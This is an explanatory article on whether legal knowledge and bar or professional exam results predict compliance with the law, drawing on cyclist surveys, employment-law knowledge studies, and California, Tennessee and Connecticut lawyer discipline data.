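# Whether Legal Knowledge and Exam Performance Predict Law-Abiding Conduct

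## Knowing the law, obeying it, and testing whether one predicts the other

Legal knowledge is a person's understanding of the rules that apply to them, and compliance is conduct that accords with the law, whatever the reason. Researchers in law, criminology and psychology study how closely the two are related. Most US law graduates must pass the bar exam before they may practise, companies train their staff in anti-bribery rules, and road safety agencies run campaigns to explain new traffic laws. Much of this is done in the expectation that people who know the law will break it less often. Recently, people have begun to ask whether AI systems that score well on legal exams also comply with the law.

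Legal knowledge might be expected to predict compliance because nobody can deliberately follow a rule they have never heard of. Yet courts do not excuse people who did not know the law, and the University of Amsterdam project described in C-LAB's *Legal knowledge and compliance* starts from that puzzle. People can also comply without legal knowledge. Most people never steal a car, though very few have read the statute on theft. Others know the rule and break it anyway, as many cyclists do according to *Traffic rule violations by cyclists in the western world* (von Stülpnagel, Huemer and Leonhardt, 2026). Legal knowledge can even help people break the law. An accountant who knows which transactions the tax office checks can hide income better than one who does not. So greater legal knowledge could predict more compliance, less compliance or neither, depending on the people and the rule.

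Intuition is a poor guide to the size of such effects. Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and van Rooij (2026), in *The People versus Behavioral Science*, asked 3,326 people how strongly various mechanisms had shaped compliance with COVID-19 rules, and compared the answers with measured associations. As a group, the respondents had a fair idea of which mechanisms mattered, but they seemed to overestimate how much.

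### What counts as knowing the law

"Knowing the law" covers several abilities. Rule knowledge is knowing what the law requires, permits or forbids. Penalty knowledge is knowing the punishment for a violation. Issue recognition is noticing that a legal rule applies to a real situation. Exam skill is the ability to give answers that earn marks. The questions are usually written, and candidates know that each one raises a legal issue because it is on the exam.

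In 2019, Danish law forbade cyclists to use a hand-held phone and set the fine at 1,000 kroner (about 130 euros). A hypothetical Copenhagen cyclist knows about the ban, so she has rule knowledge, but she thinks the fine is a couple of hundred kroner, so she lacks penalty knowledge. She has the exam skill to answer a researcher's multiple-choice question about cyclists and phones correctly. The next morning, she rides to an unfamiliar address, following the map on the phone in her hand. Despite her exam skill, she does not realize that this is "using a phone", which is a failure of issue recognition.

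Real cyclists may make the same mistake. Brandt, Haustein and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclists’ handheld phone use and traffic rule knowledge*, cite a Dutch report in which far fewer people admitted to using a phone in traffic when asked a general question than when asked about particular uses. Perceived risk is a separate concept, meaning how likely a person thinks it is that a violation will be caught and punished. It is a belief about the police, and the Copenhagen cyclist could be right or wrong about it whether or not she knows the rule.

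Legal training does not guarantee that a person will recognise a legal issue. Jelle But, a PhD candidate in constitutional law, tested whether 1,333 people could recognise situations in which constitutional norms or values apply. Universiteit Leiden's *Legal professionals do not have a better understanding of the constitution* (2023) reports that lawyers and other legal professionals did no better than people without a legal background. This was one survey about one branch of law, and a tax lawyer may go years without dealing with the constitution.

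The better-educated respondents in But's survey were also more confident in their knowledge but scored no higher, so asking people whether they know the law is no substitute for testing them. Denvir, Balmer and Pleasence reached the same view of self-reported knowledge of rights in *When legal rights are not a reality*, noting that some people overestimate what the law entitles them to and others underestimate it.

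### Four ways to measure conduct

Conduct is harder to measure than knowledge because people who break the law have reason to hide it. Researchers often use official sanctions as a measure, such as fines, convictions or, for lawyers, professional discipline. Discipline means a reprimand, suspension, loss of licence or similar penalty from a lawyer's licensing body. Sanction records are cheap to obtain and can cover a whole profession, but they omit violations that went unnoticed, unreported or unpursued.

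Self-reports can include conduct that no official saw, but they miss violations that people forget, lie about or never recognised as violations. The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Brandt and colleagues asked about the traffic rules at the end of their questionnaire so that the question would not influence what cyclists admitted about their phone use.

Researchers can observe conduct directly, for example by counting violations at a road junction or riding along in a patrol car. This method doesn't rely on people to report their own offences. But people who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, much lawbreaking happens in private, and the observer has to judge on the spot whether what they saw was lawful.

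In an audit, an examiner goes through the records of a case, such as a tax return and the receipts behind it. If the authority picks cases at random, the results can represent the whole population, which sanction records almost never can. Audits are expensive, though, and they miss anything that isn't recorded, such as wages paid in cash.

These errors matter more if they affect some people more than others, and they may, because knowing the law can affect which violations get recorded. Someone who has never heard of a rule will honestly deny breaking it, and someone who knows it well knows which details to leave out of the file. A study can therefore find a link between knowledge and recorded violations when there is no link between knowledge and actual violations, or miss a link that does exist.

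### Correlation, risk and cause

Suppose a researcher has a legal knowledge test score and a compliance score for each of a thousand people. The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how the two scores move together, and it runs from −1 to 1. When r is 1, the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so a person's knowledge score predicts their compliance score exactly. When r is 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in compliance that a straight line fitted to the scores accounts for. A correlation of 0.30, which many social scientists would welcome, accounts for 9% of that variation.

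When the outcome is rare, researchers tend to report risks instead. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 low scorers on an exam later receive a sanction, compared with 10 of every 1,000 high scorers (the figures are invented). The low scorers have twice the risk, but the difference is one percentage point. An agency might reasonably consider the doubled risk when deciding where to send its inspectors, but anyone judging a single low scorer should give more weight to the fact that 98% of low scorers never receive a sanction.

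A link of either kind may come from a confounder, a third factor that affects both knowledge and conduct. For example, conscientious people may both read the rules and follow them, even if reading the rules doesn't make them more likely to comply. Researchers try to account for this by comparing people who are similar on the other factors they have measured, which can change the results considerably.

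Brandt and colleagues surveyed 568 people in Denmark and found no raw link between respondents' beliefs about the rule and whether they had used a handheld phone while cycling (p = 0.92). But after the researchers controlled for age, cycling frequency, friends' attitudes and several other factors, cyclists who believed there was no ban had 1.92 times the odds of phone use.

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so for a cyclist who would otherwise have a 35% chance of using the phone, the figure means a chance of about 51%, not that phone use is "92% more likely". The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 (almost no difference) to 3.53. Some of the change from the raw result may have arisen because the raw test compared four possible answers about the rule, while the adjusted model grouped them into two.

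Even a solid adjusted figure would not show that knowing about the ban reduced phone use, and Brandt and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. They asked whether people had ever used a phone while cycling and what they believed about the rule now. A rider who learned of the ban when an officer stopped her for using a phone would count as a knowledgeable phone user, even though the violation led to the knowledge. Social norms seem to matter at least as much as knowledge. Each extra point on a five-point scale of how normal phone use was among friends and in general was associated with about twice the odds of phone use. The ban also had no obvious effect on overall rates. Handheld use was 36.8% in Denmark and 35.4% among the 487 Dutch cyclists in the same survey, who had no such ban until 1 July 2019, about two weeks before the survey closed.

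The claim that legal knowledge predicts conduct needs different evidence from the claim that teaching the law changes conduct. Knowledge predicts conduct if people who know more also comply more, for whatever reason. Showing that teaching works requires teaching the law to one group, ideally chosen at random, and comparing that group's conduct with everyone else's. Either claim can be true without the other. If conscientiousness leads to both knowledge and compliance, a test will identify the compliant people, but a course won't change how the rest behave. If nobody in a firm has heard of a new reporting duty, knowledge can't predict who complies because every employee scores zero, but a memo about the duty might still change what half of them do.

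That firm is an extreme case of a common difficulty. A correlation needs spread, and it weakens when researchers can observe only people within a narrow band of scores. Statisticians call this range restriction. It matters for any study of practising lawyers, almost all of whom passed the exam in question. Let r be the correlation in the full population, and let u be the spread of scores in the observed group (their standard deviation) as a fraction of the full spread. Then:

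observed correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.30 and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among everyone who sits the exam but 5 among those who go on to practise, then u = 0.5. The numerator is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the denominator is √(1 − 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.25) = √0.9325, or about 0.966. The observed correlation is therefore 0.15 / 0.966, or about 0.16. The share of variation accounted for drops from 9% to a little over 2%, although the relation between knowledge and conduct has not changed.

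The formula holds when people are selected directly on the score and the relation is linear, with even scatter around the line. It is easy to misuse. A weak correlation among lawyers is consistent with a stronger one in the full population, but correcting a correlation of zero still gives zero. Nobody can check the corrected figure directly, because people who failed the exam and never practised have no record of conduct as lawyers.

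### How much law people know

Many people do not know the law, so differences in legal knowledge could help explain who breaks it. van Rooij (2021), in *Do People Know the Law?*, reviewed the empirical research on legal knowledge across employment, family affairs, criminal justice, education and health care, and found ignorance and misunderstanding common in all of them. How common they are depends on the law, the people and the country. Adam Fine and van Rooij write in Global Relay's *What behavioral science teaches us about compliance* that even school administrators do not know education law and that doctors do not know key parts of the law on health care and medical liability. Pleasence, Balmer and Denvir (2017), in *Wrong about rights*, used survey data from England and Wales and found a substantial deficit in knowledge even among people to whom the rights in question directly applied.

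Van Rooij's review cites evidence that people fill gaps in their legal knowledge by assuming the law matches their own norms. In *Law, Belief and Aspiration*, Rowell tested this by asking 869 people in six US states what their state's law was on ten topics and what it should be. According to Brian Tamanaha's 2017 review of the study in Jotwell, respondents were wrong about a third of the time, with correct answers ranging from 83% on state taxes to 47% on whether a person must report a felony to the police. People knew no more about the topics they thought important than about the others. On four of the ten topics, what people wanted the law to be predicted their beliefs about it better than the actual law did. The direction of influence is unclear, since people may also come to approve of whatever they believe the law to be.

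Pauline Kim's surveys of American workers show the mechanism in more detail. Under employment at will, the default rule in nearly every US state, an employer may dismiss a worker for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, unless a contract says otherwise or the motive is one of a few the law forbids, such as race or sex. *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (Kim 1997) surveyed people with good reason to care about this rule. Between August and October 1996, Kim approached 398 people waiting to claim unemployment benefit at offices in and around St. Louis, Missouri, and 337 completed her questionnaire. It described eight dismissals and ruled out any contract or unlawful discrimination. The instructions told respondents to answer as they believed a court would, not as they wanted the case to come out.

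| Reason for the dismissal | Lawful in Missouri? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| To hire someone else for the same job at lower pay | Yes | 82.2% |
| Unsatisfactory work | Yes | 7.7% |
| Worker reported a colleague's theft to a supervisor | Yes | 79.2% |
| Employer wrongly believed that the worker stole money | Yes | 87.2% |
| Worker reported fire-safety violations to a government agency | No | 8.9% |
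| Lack of work | Yes | 18.7% |
| Personal dislike | Yes | 89.0% |
| Worker refused to take part in illegal billing | No | 10.4% |

Most of these workers were quite consistently applying the wrong rule, that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone. Their average score was 51%, which is about what guessing would produce on questions with two possible answers, but this belief would produce a similar score. Someone who firmly held it would get exactly four of the eight questions right, because poor work and lack of work are good reasons, and the two unlawful dismissals are unlawful under either rule. When Kim set aside the questions about poor work and lack of work, the average fell to 40%, and 63% of respondents got exactly two of the remaining six right, as someone with that belief would.

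Kim asked again about the worker replaced by someone cheaper, this time adding that the company's manual reserved the right to dismiss "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Of the 277 respondents who had first called that dismissal unlawful, 74% still did.

The St. Louis respondents had just lost a job, and Kim concedes that the instructions may not have kept them from answering out of grievance. But *Norms, learning, and law* (Kim, 1999) reports remarkably similar patterns of answers in New York and California. Courts in the three states differ a good deal in how readily they enforce an employer's promise of job security, with California's generous and Missouri's strict. If workers had picked up their beliefs from the law around them, their answers should have differed more, so the beliefs more likely came from a shared sense of what is fair.

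Kim tested workers on their rights, but the rule against certain dismissals binds employers, so her surveys show how badly people can misread the law but not whether misreading it leads them to break it. People who misread the law may often still comply with it. In passages quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, van Rooij argues that less legal knowledge does not automatically mean less compliance, because people whose norms happen to match the law will comply without knowing the law. For example, an employer who shares the workers' mistaken belief that dismissal requires a good reason, and acts on it, will rarely end up in court. The same argument implies that ignorance should reduce compliance most where people could not guess the rule from their sense of fairness, as with a filing deadline or a reporting threshold.

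## Bar exam scores and later lawyer discipline

Lawyers are a convenient group for studying the link between legal knowledge and conduct, because nearly all American lawyers have passed an exam on the law and their licensing bodies keep records of discipline. In California, Tennessee and Connecticut, researchers found that lawyers who did badly on the bar exam were more likely to be disciplined later, although the great majority never were. The reason for this link is much less clear.

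### What the exam tests and what lawyers do wrong

By 2022, 36 states had adopted the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical written tasks. Markovic (2022) writes in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* that bar exams measure knowledge of substantive law and the ability to spot legal issues quickly without books. They do not test counselling, negotiation or spoken communication. A separate exam, the MPRE, covers the rules of lawyers' own conduct. A bar exam score therefore mostly measures exam skill and knowledge of the rules in subjects such as contracts and property.

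Lawyers are seldom disciplined for incompetence. In Connecticut, only 4% of violations concerned the duty of competence, according to Markovic, who cites Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2013), *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*. *Professional Responsibility Review 2010*, a survey of Connecticut decisions, lists the most common violation as failing to answer the disciplinary authorities in time, which featured in 33% of the cases, followed by breaches of the rules on fees, diligence, communication, general misconduct and the safekeeping of clients' property. Incompetent representation is not a major source of complaints or discipline in Illinois either, according to a commentary in JURIST (2020).

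The 4% figure may understate the role of competence. *Professional Responsibility Review 2014* lists competence among the most common violations in Connecticut that year, though only 49 cases ended in discipline. The categories also overlap. A lawyer who finds a tax dispute too difficult may leave it untouched for six months, and the authorities could well record that as a lack of diligence.

However, a lawyer who has forgotten everything they learned for the bar exam can still satisfy the duty of competence by studying for the case or by working with a colleague who knows the field.

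### Estimating the scores of California lawyers

In the largest of the three studies, *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) examined whether the lower cut score California was then considering would lead to more discipline. They had no bar exam scores, because the state does not reveal them even to candidates who pass, so they estimated the scores in several steps.

A script collected the law school, admission date and public discipline record of 240,707 lawyers from the State Bar's website. All had joined the California bar from 1975 to 2016. Of these, 1,877 had been disbarred, 1,150 had resigned with charges pending, and 3,426 had some other public record of discipline. In total, 2.7% of the lawyers had a record. Almost none had one in their first ten years of practice, but about 5% did after 35 years and 7% after 40.

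Next, Anderson and Muller estimated each law school's typical score on the LSAT, the admission test for law school, by averaging the 25th and 75th percentile scores of the classes that entered from 1996 to 2006. They converted this into an expected bar exam score using figures from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the multistate exams, and assigned that score to every graduate of the school. The estimate for someone who graduated in 1978 was therefore based on the LSAT scores of students who entered two decades later. Anderson and Muller defend this on the ground that the ranking of law schools has hardly changed since the 1920s.

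Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to 104,992 lawyers, leaving out anyone who graduated after 2006 because discipline comes so late. A logistic regression is a standard way to model a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up the contributions of the predictors to get the logarithm of the odds, which then converts into a probability between 0 and 1. If s is the estimated bar exam score divided by ten and t is the number of years since admission, their formula is:

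log-odds = 15.98 − 0.138s − 0.186t + 0.0016st

probability = e^(log-odds) / (1 + e^(log-odds))

California's cut score was 1440 out of 2000, so s = 144 for a lawyer who barely passed. After 35 years, the log-odds of discipline are 15.98 − 19.872 − 6.51 + 8.064 = −2.338. Since e^−2.338 is about 0.0965, the probability is 0.0965 / 1.0965, or 8.8%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

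| Estimated score | Where the score comes from | Log-odds at 35 years | Chance of discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1330 | New York's cut score, which some wanted for California | −1.436 | 19.2% |
| 1440 | California's cut score at the time | −2.338 | 8.8% |
| 1552.5 | Average for people who passed at the first attempt | −3.261 | 3.7% |

At 35 years the formula simplifies to 9.47 − 0.082s. Each ten-point drop in exam score multiplies the odds of discipline by about 1.09, so the odds at a score of 1330 are about 2.5 times the odds at 1440.

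The 19% figure is the least certain of the three. Almost every nationally accredited law school had an estimated average above 1440, so the model was based on very little data near 1330. Anderson and Muller note that if the true relation is linear rather than curved, the rate at 1330 would be closer to 15%. They think the true rate is more likely to be above 19%, because the data include only those graduates of the weakest schools who eventually passed.

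### School averages and individual scores

The model's estimates of school averages seem good. It predicted 1605 for Stanford and 1570 for the University of Southern California, and the actual averages the State Bar released for July 2016 were 1620 and 1562. But even an accurate school average is weak evidence of any one graduate's score. Even individual LSAT scores correlate at only 0.57 with scores on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, and so account for about a third of the variation in those scores.

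Strong and weak candidates from the same school have the same estimate, so the model never compares them. In a hypothetical example, graduates of school A average 1600 on the exam and 3% of them face discipline, while graduates of school B average 1450 and 8% face discipline. Within each school, strong and weak candidates face discipline at the same rate. A regression on school averages would still find that discipline falls as scores rise. It would give a graduate of school A who scored 1440 a risk of more than 8%, when her actual risk is 3%. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. The 8.8% in the table applies to graduates of a school that averages 1440. It applies to individuals who scored 1440 only if differences within schools resemble differences between schools.

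Anderson and Muller knew of the problem and looked for a check that used individual records. The State Bar's website gives the month each lawyer joined. People who pass the July exam join in December, and the vast majority of them passed on their first attempt. People who pass the February exam join in June, and more than half of them had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had a discipline record, compared with 9.1% of the June group.

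Each group is a mixture, so the true gap between first-time passers and repeaters must be wider. Let f be the discipline rate for first-time passers and r the rate for repeaters. Anderson and Muller do not print their equations, but these reproduce their answer:

December: 0.9f + 0.1r = 4.7%

June: 0.4f + 0.6r = 9.1%

The solution is f = 3.8% for first-time passers and r = 12.6% for repeaters. The rate for first-time passers nearly matches the 3.7% from the regression. For repeaters, the regression gives about 15% at their average first-attempt score of 1367.5. Anderson and Muller lower this to 12%, arguing that people who later passed must have a true ability slightly above 1400.

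This check is better evidence than the regression because it classifies individuals without using their school's LSAT scores. But it depends on the share of repeaters in the June group. Anderson and Muller cite exam statistics from 2018, although the lawyers in question joined the bar around 1980. If repeaters had made up 80% of the group rather than 60%, the rates would be 4.1% and 10.4%, a smaller gap but still a large one. The comparison also doesn't separate the exam result from other factors associated with lower-ranked schools, which repeaters are more likely to have attended.

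They also cite evidence from California, which often makes lawyers retake the bar exam before it lifts a sanction. Between 2011 and 2018, these lawyers passed on only 37 of 360 attempts (10.3%). This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because nobody knows how many lawyers with clean records would pass a closed-book exam twenty years after they last studied for one.

### How well bar failure predicts discipline

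Repeaters' 12.6% risk of discipline over 35 years is more than three times the 3.8% risk for lawyers who passed the bar exam at the first attempt, but exam history would still be of limited use for predicting which lawyers are disciplined. If 800 of every 1,000 lawyers passed at the first attempt and 200 were repeaters (an assumed split), about 30 of the first-time passers and 25 of the repeaters would be disciplined. More than half of the disciplined lawyers would therefore have passed at the first attempt, and 175 of the 200 repeaters would have clean records.

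For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is the difference in risk, multiplied by the square root of the product of the two group shares, and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The overall risk here is 5.56%, so:

correlation = 0.088 × √(0.8 × 0.2) / √(0.0556 × 0.9444) = 0.0352 / 0.229 ≈ 0.15

Whether a lawyer passed the bar exam on the first attempt therefore accounts for a little over 2% of the variation in discipline. Because there are far more repeaters than disciplined lawyers, the correlation would have been only about 0.49 even if every disciplined lawyer had repeated the exam. Someone shown one lawyer with a discipline record and one without could guess that the repeater has the record, and toss a coin if both or neither repeated. They would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

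On these figures, a state that refused to license anyone who repeated the bar exam would turn away seven people who would never have faced discipline for each one who would. Exam results would be more useful for deciding who should get extra help. Anderson and Muller describe the predictive power of their measures as modest and suggest that licensing bodies could use exam results to offer support early in a lawyer's career, before anything goes wrong.

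They also say that they do not infer a causal relationship, but they expect a lower cut score to produce more discipline, whatever the reason for the link between scores and discipline. That doesn't quite follow from their data, because school averages cannot establish that the people a lower cut score would let in have the risk that the model attaches to their scores. Many of those people would also have passed at a later attempt and entered the profession anyway.

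### Tennessee and Connecticut

Jeffrey Kinsler, a law professor at Belmont University, counted how many attempts individual lawyers needed to pass the bar exam. Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018) gives the main results, from Tennessee bar exams between 2005 and 2014. Among lawyers who passed on the first attempt, 8.64 per 1,000 faced discipline. The rate was 15.77 per 1,000 for those who needed two attempts and 26.32 for those who needed four or more.

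The steady rise makes a statistical accident unlikely, and the link does not depend on school averages. The rates are much lower than California's, presumably because Kinsler followed lawyers for at most a decade. Even among lawyers with four or more attempts, over 97% had no discipline record. Kinsler nonetheless recommends that every state limit candidates to three attempts.

*A Rebuttal to Kinsler's and to Anderson and Muller's Studies* (2019) argues that a correlation between exam results and discipline does not prove that one causes the other, and that the data do not justify drastic remedies. This objection is stronger against Kinsler's limit than against Anderson and Muller, who said they were not drawing a causal conclusion and took no position on where to set the cut score.

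The Connecticut study did more than the others to account for confounders. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman read the admission files of people who joined the state's bar from 1989 to 1992. These files exist because applicants must show good character, and they cover criminal convictions, debts, traffic violations, mental health and other matters. The researchers took all 152 lawyers from those years who had faced discipline by 2009 and added a random sample of lawyers who had not (Levin, 2015, *The Folly of Expecting Evil*). The statistical analysis covered 1,343 people. About 2.4% of the lawyers who joined in those years faced discipline, and the complaint that led to it came an average of 10.7 years after admission.

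Earlier failure on the bar exam significantly predicted discipline when the researchers controlled for many of the character variables, but not when they also included law school grades and the rank of the law school. Muller highlights the result without grades and rank in Excess of Democracy's *A literature review of some studies about the bar exam*, and Anderson and Muller report both results in a footnote.

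Legal knowledge may still matter, because law school grades also measure legal knowledge and exam skill, and higher grades were associated with less discipline. Grades and bar results are also strongly correlated, at 0.63 in New York research by Michael Kane and colleagues, quoted in Excess of Democracy. With only 145 sanctioned lawyers whose files could be analysed, the Connecticut researchers had little chance of separating the two. The better reading is that bar results added no detectable information about later discipline beyond what law school grades already provided.

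Several predictors in the Connecticut data had nothing to do with legal knowledge:

| Characteristic at admission | Associated change in the probability of discipline |
|---|---|
| Male rather than female | +2.5 percentage points |
| Law school ranked in the top half rather than the bottom half | −1.7 points |
| Delinquent credit accounts | +2.7 points |
| Each traffic violation | +0.4 points |
| Each additional $1,000 of student debt | +0.04 points |

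A lawyer's sex predicted discipline at least as well as the rank of their law school. Women made up 40% of the sample but 16.6% of the lawyers who faced discipline. Men presumably know as much law as women, so something other than knowledge can produce differences of this size.

The researchers then tried to identify the sanctioned lawyers using all the information in the files. They counted the model as predicting discipline if it gave a lawyer a probability above 50%. It correctly classified all 1,198 lawyers with clean records but identified only two of the 145 who had been disciplined. A 50% threshold is very high for something that happens to one lawyer in forty. A 5% threshold would have identified more of the disciplined lawyers, but it would also have flagged large numbers who were never disciplined. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman doubt that any regulator would refuse a licence even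 to an applicant with twice the usual risk, which would still be only 5%.

### Why people who fail might face more discipline

The explanation most closely tied to legal knowledge is that lawyers who know less law make more mistakes, some of which lead to discipline. Kinsler's data give this some support, since lawyers who had failed the exam were especially likely to be disciplined for neglecting clients or for incompetence. But neglect is very different from incompetence, and Above the Law reports the two together. Attributing the pattern to legal knowledge would require a separate figure for incompetence.

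Complaints against lawyers in Illinois are weak evidence against this explanation. If competence prevented violations, complaints per lawyer should fall as lawyers gain experience, but there is no such pattern, according to the commentary in JURIST. However, lawyers' responsibilities also change with experience. A new lawyer often works under supervision and doesn't handle clients' money, while a lawyer with fifteen years' experience may run the office.

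#### Where lawyers work

Levin and Markovic both favour an explanation based on careers. Grades and law school reputation largely determine a graduate's first job. Graduates of top schools tend to join large firms, while graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work alone or in small firms, where discipline is more common. Exam results could therefore predict discipline even if legal knowledge had no effect on lawyers' behaviour.

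Levin notes that lawyers in small practices often receive sanctions for lapses such as neglecting a case or failing to return calls, and that poor office support may be to blame. Suppose two lawyers know the same amount of law and are equally honest, but one works at a firm with 500 lawyers and the other works alone. At the firm, the accounts department pays clients' money into the right account, and a colleague covers for the lawyer when she is ill. When the lawyer who works alone has pneumonia, nobody answers the phone for two weeks, he misses a filing deadline, and a client complains.

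A 2001 State Bar of California report, which Anderson and Muller cite, found that lawyers in solo practice accounted for about two-thirds of complaints over one year, 68% of investigations and 78% of completed prosecutions. These shares are hard to interpret without the proportion of lawyers who work alone, which Anderson and Muller do not give. The rise from 68% to 78% may occur because solo practitioners commit more serious violations or because they are less able to fight the charges.

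Levin's Connecticut study provides some indirect support. The rank of a lawyer's school predicted the less severe kind of discipline, as one would expect if lower-ranked schools led to understaffed offices rather than to dishonesty. The journal version, *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), likewise suggests that some of the links may have more to do with the course of a lawyer's career than with any tendency towards misconduct. The Tennessee data are evidence against this explanation. Lawyers there who had failed the exam were also more likely to be suspended or disbarred, which would not normally happen for failing to answer clients' calls.

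Neither the Connecticut nor the California researchers had data on where each lawyer worked, so the explanation is plausible but untested. A test could compare solo practitioners who passed the exam on their first attempt with those who did not. The results would need careful interpretation, because failing the exam can itself change where someone works. A graduate who fails in July may lose a job offer and end up opening an office alone. Failing would then contribute to the later discipline through the lost job rather than through any gap in legal knowledge.

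#### What they practise, and who complains

The type of law a lawyer practices may matter, as well as the size of the office. Disciplinary authorities rely mostly on complaints, and some clients are more likely to complain than others. A parent who has lost a custody case may write to the state bar, while a company unhappy with its lawyers can hire others. The three studies include no figures on practice area, so we can only guess how much it matters.

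Some misconduct rarely reaches disciplinary authorities. Levin observes that overbilling is fairly common and hard to detect, that malpractice claims may settle without any sanction, and that courts usually deal with conflicts of interest by removing the lawyer from the case. If lawyers with high scores work where violations tend to go unpunished, discipline records will exaggerate the difference between their conduct and that of other lawyers. Anderson and Muller also raise the possibility that graduates of elite schools are better at hiding their misconduct.

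#### Habits and money

Kinsler attributes the link between bar exam failure and discipline to a confounder. He argues that poor study habits or weak academic skills cause people to fail the exam and later to neglect their clients. The Connecticut results fit this quite well, since unpaid bills and traffic violations both predicted discipline, and both might be signs of a disorganised person. The most common violation in the 2010 Connecticut review was failing to answer the disciplinary authorities, which a lawyer can avoid without any legal learning, just by opening the letter and replying on time.

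But people may also leave bills unpaid because they have little money. Levin suggests that applicants with bad credit or large student debts may come from poorer families, attend cheaper or less prestigious schools and end up in small practices. Anderson and Muller suggest that money could also affect conduct directly, because a well-paid lawyer feels less temptation to take money from a client's account. They add that social or racial disparities in how the authorities investigate and prosecute lawyers could explain part of the gap, but they lacked the data to examine this.

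The career, diligence and money explanations can all be true at once, and each predicts the pattern the three studies found. California could do the most to tell them apart. Anderson and Muller called on state licensing bodies to match their records of individual scores with the dates of any discipline. This would remove the need for school averages and show whether low scorers are disciplined sooner. No state appears to have published such an analysis.

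#### Candidates who never pass

All of these studies leave out people who never passed the exam. Markovic cites a 1998 estimate that about 5% of graduates of nationally accredited law schools who sit the exam never pass it. *Marooned* (2010) puts the number who never passed at around 150,000, or one in ten law graduates, including those from unaccredited schools.

Range restriction may therefore have weakened the observed link. But people who never passed might not have followed the same pattern. Those who passed on the fourth attempt were determined enough to keep trying, and those who gave up may have differed from them in ways that matter for conduct.

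### Doctors

Research on doctors has an advantage because medical schools and hospitals record how trainees behave as well as how they score. Levin summarises two studies by Maxine Papadakis and colleagues. One, from 2005, compared the medical school records of 235 graduates whom state medical boards later disciplined with those of a control group. Later discipline was strongly associated with unprofessional behaviour that supervisors had noted at medical school, and less strongly with low scores on the medical school admission test and poor grades in the first two years.

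The Connecticut researchers could not make the same comparison because no file in their sample, including those of lawyers who later faced discipline, recorded a penalty for academic misconduct. In the late 1980s, between 40% and 60% of American undergraduates admitted to cheating, but law schools either missed most of it or dealt with it informally. Past behaviour predicted discipline better than exam results did among doctors, and it might have done the same among lawyers if anyone had recorded it.

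In 2008 Papadakis and colleagues studied doctors who had trained in internal medicine. Those with a low score on the specialty's certification exam had nearly twice the usual risk of later discipline, and so did those with low ratings for professionalism. In Tennessee, lawyers who needed a second attempt at the bar exam also had nearly twice the risk. The certification exam predicted discipline no more strongly than bar failure did, even though it is much closer to a doctor's daily work than the bar exam is to most lawyers' work. Most of the doctors who had performed poorly in training never faced discipline.

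## Whether requiring exams or testing ethics rules reduces misconduct

The link between exam results and discipline cannot show whether the exam itself prevents misconduct, because lawyers who fail it also differ in other ways from those who pass. A change of policy is better evidence, since a new exam requirement applies to strong and weak graduates alike. Suppose the class of 1986 has to pass the exam, and the class of 1983, from the same school and heading for the same jobs, did not. If the later class commits less misconduct, the requirement is a plausible cause, because the two classes started out much the same. But anything else that changed between 1983 and 1986 could also explain the difference.

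### Four states that began to require the exam

Under the diploma privilege, a state lets graduates of certain law schools practice law without taking a bar exam. Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia abolished it in the 1980s, which left Wisconsin as the only state to keep it. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, used these four decisions to estimate how an exam requirement affects public sanctions against lawyers.

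In each state the privilege had covered the graduates of a single law school. Rozema compared graduates who got their licences before the change with those who got them after it. He then set the difference against the change over the same years among lawyers in nearby states that left their exam rules alone. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (rate after − rate before, at the four schools) − (rate after − rate before, in the comparison states)

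As an invented example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 graduates of the four schools were sanctioned before the change and 38 after it, while the rate in the comparison states fell from 50 to 48. The four schools' rate fell by 12 per 1,000, but a drop of 2 would presumably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 per 1,000. This method assumes that, without the exam, the rate for the four schools' graduates would have followed the same trend as the rate in the comparison states.

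Rozema found almost no difference in sanction rates ten years into lawyers' careers. The article's conclusion, which TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* reprints, gives a sanction rate of 1.7% for lawyers licensed without the exam and between 0.8% and 2.0% for those who had to pass it. Small differences appeared in the second decade. After 25 years, the requirement had reduced the share of lawyers with a sanction from 5.1% to 3.9%.

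That is a relative reduction of about 24%. The same reduction applied to the 1.7% at ten years would give 1.3%, well inside Rozema's range. The early results therefore don't rule out an effect of the exam on young lawyers. So few of them face discipline that an effect of this size would be hard to detect.

An exam could reduce misconduct by keeping some people out or by making everyone study. Keeping people out is unlikely to account for the whole gap. If the exam excluded 5% of graduates in these four states, about the national share who never pass, and did nothing else, the sanction rate x in the excluded group would have to satisfy:

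0.95 × 3.9% + 0.05 × x = 5.1%

This gives x ≈ 28%, about seven times the rate among the lawyers who were admitted. The rate among California's repeaters was only about 13%, even over a longer period. If the exam excluded 10% of graduates, x would still be 16%. So either the exam affected people who passed it, or something else changed at the same time.

Markovic points out that all four states adopted the MPRE, the separate test of lawyers' conduct rules, when they abolished diploma privilege, and that one of them also tightened its review of applicants' character. Rozema concedes that his estimates reflect the combined effect of all the licensing changes, including changes to the rules that bar applicants with felony convictions.

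Markovic also argues that an exam taken at the start of a career should have its effect soon afterwards, not decades later. This argument is less persuasive because it applies equally to the MPRE, which Markovic thinks may matter more and which candidates take at about the same age. Discipline is also rare early in a career, so an early effect of either exam would be hard to detect.

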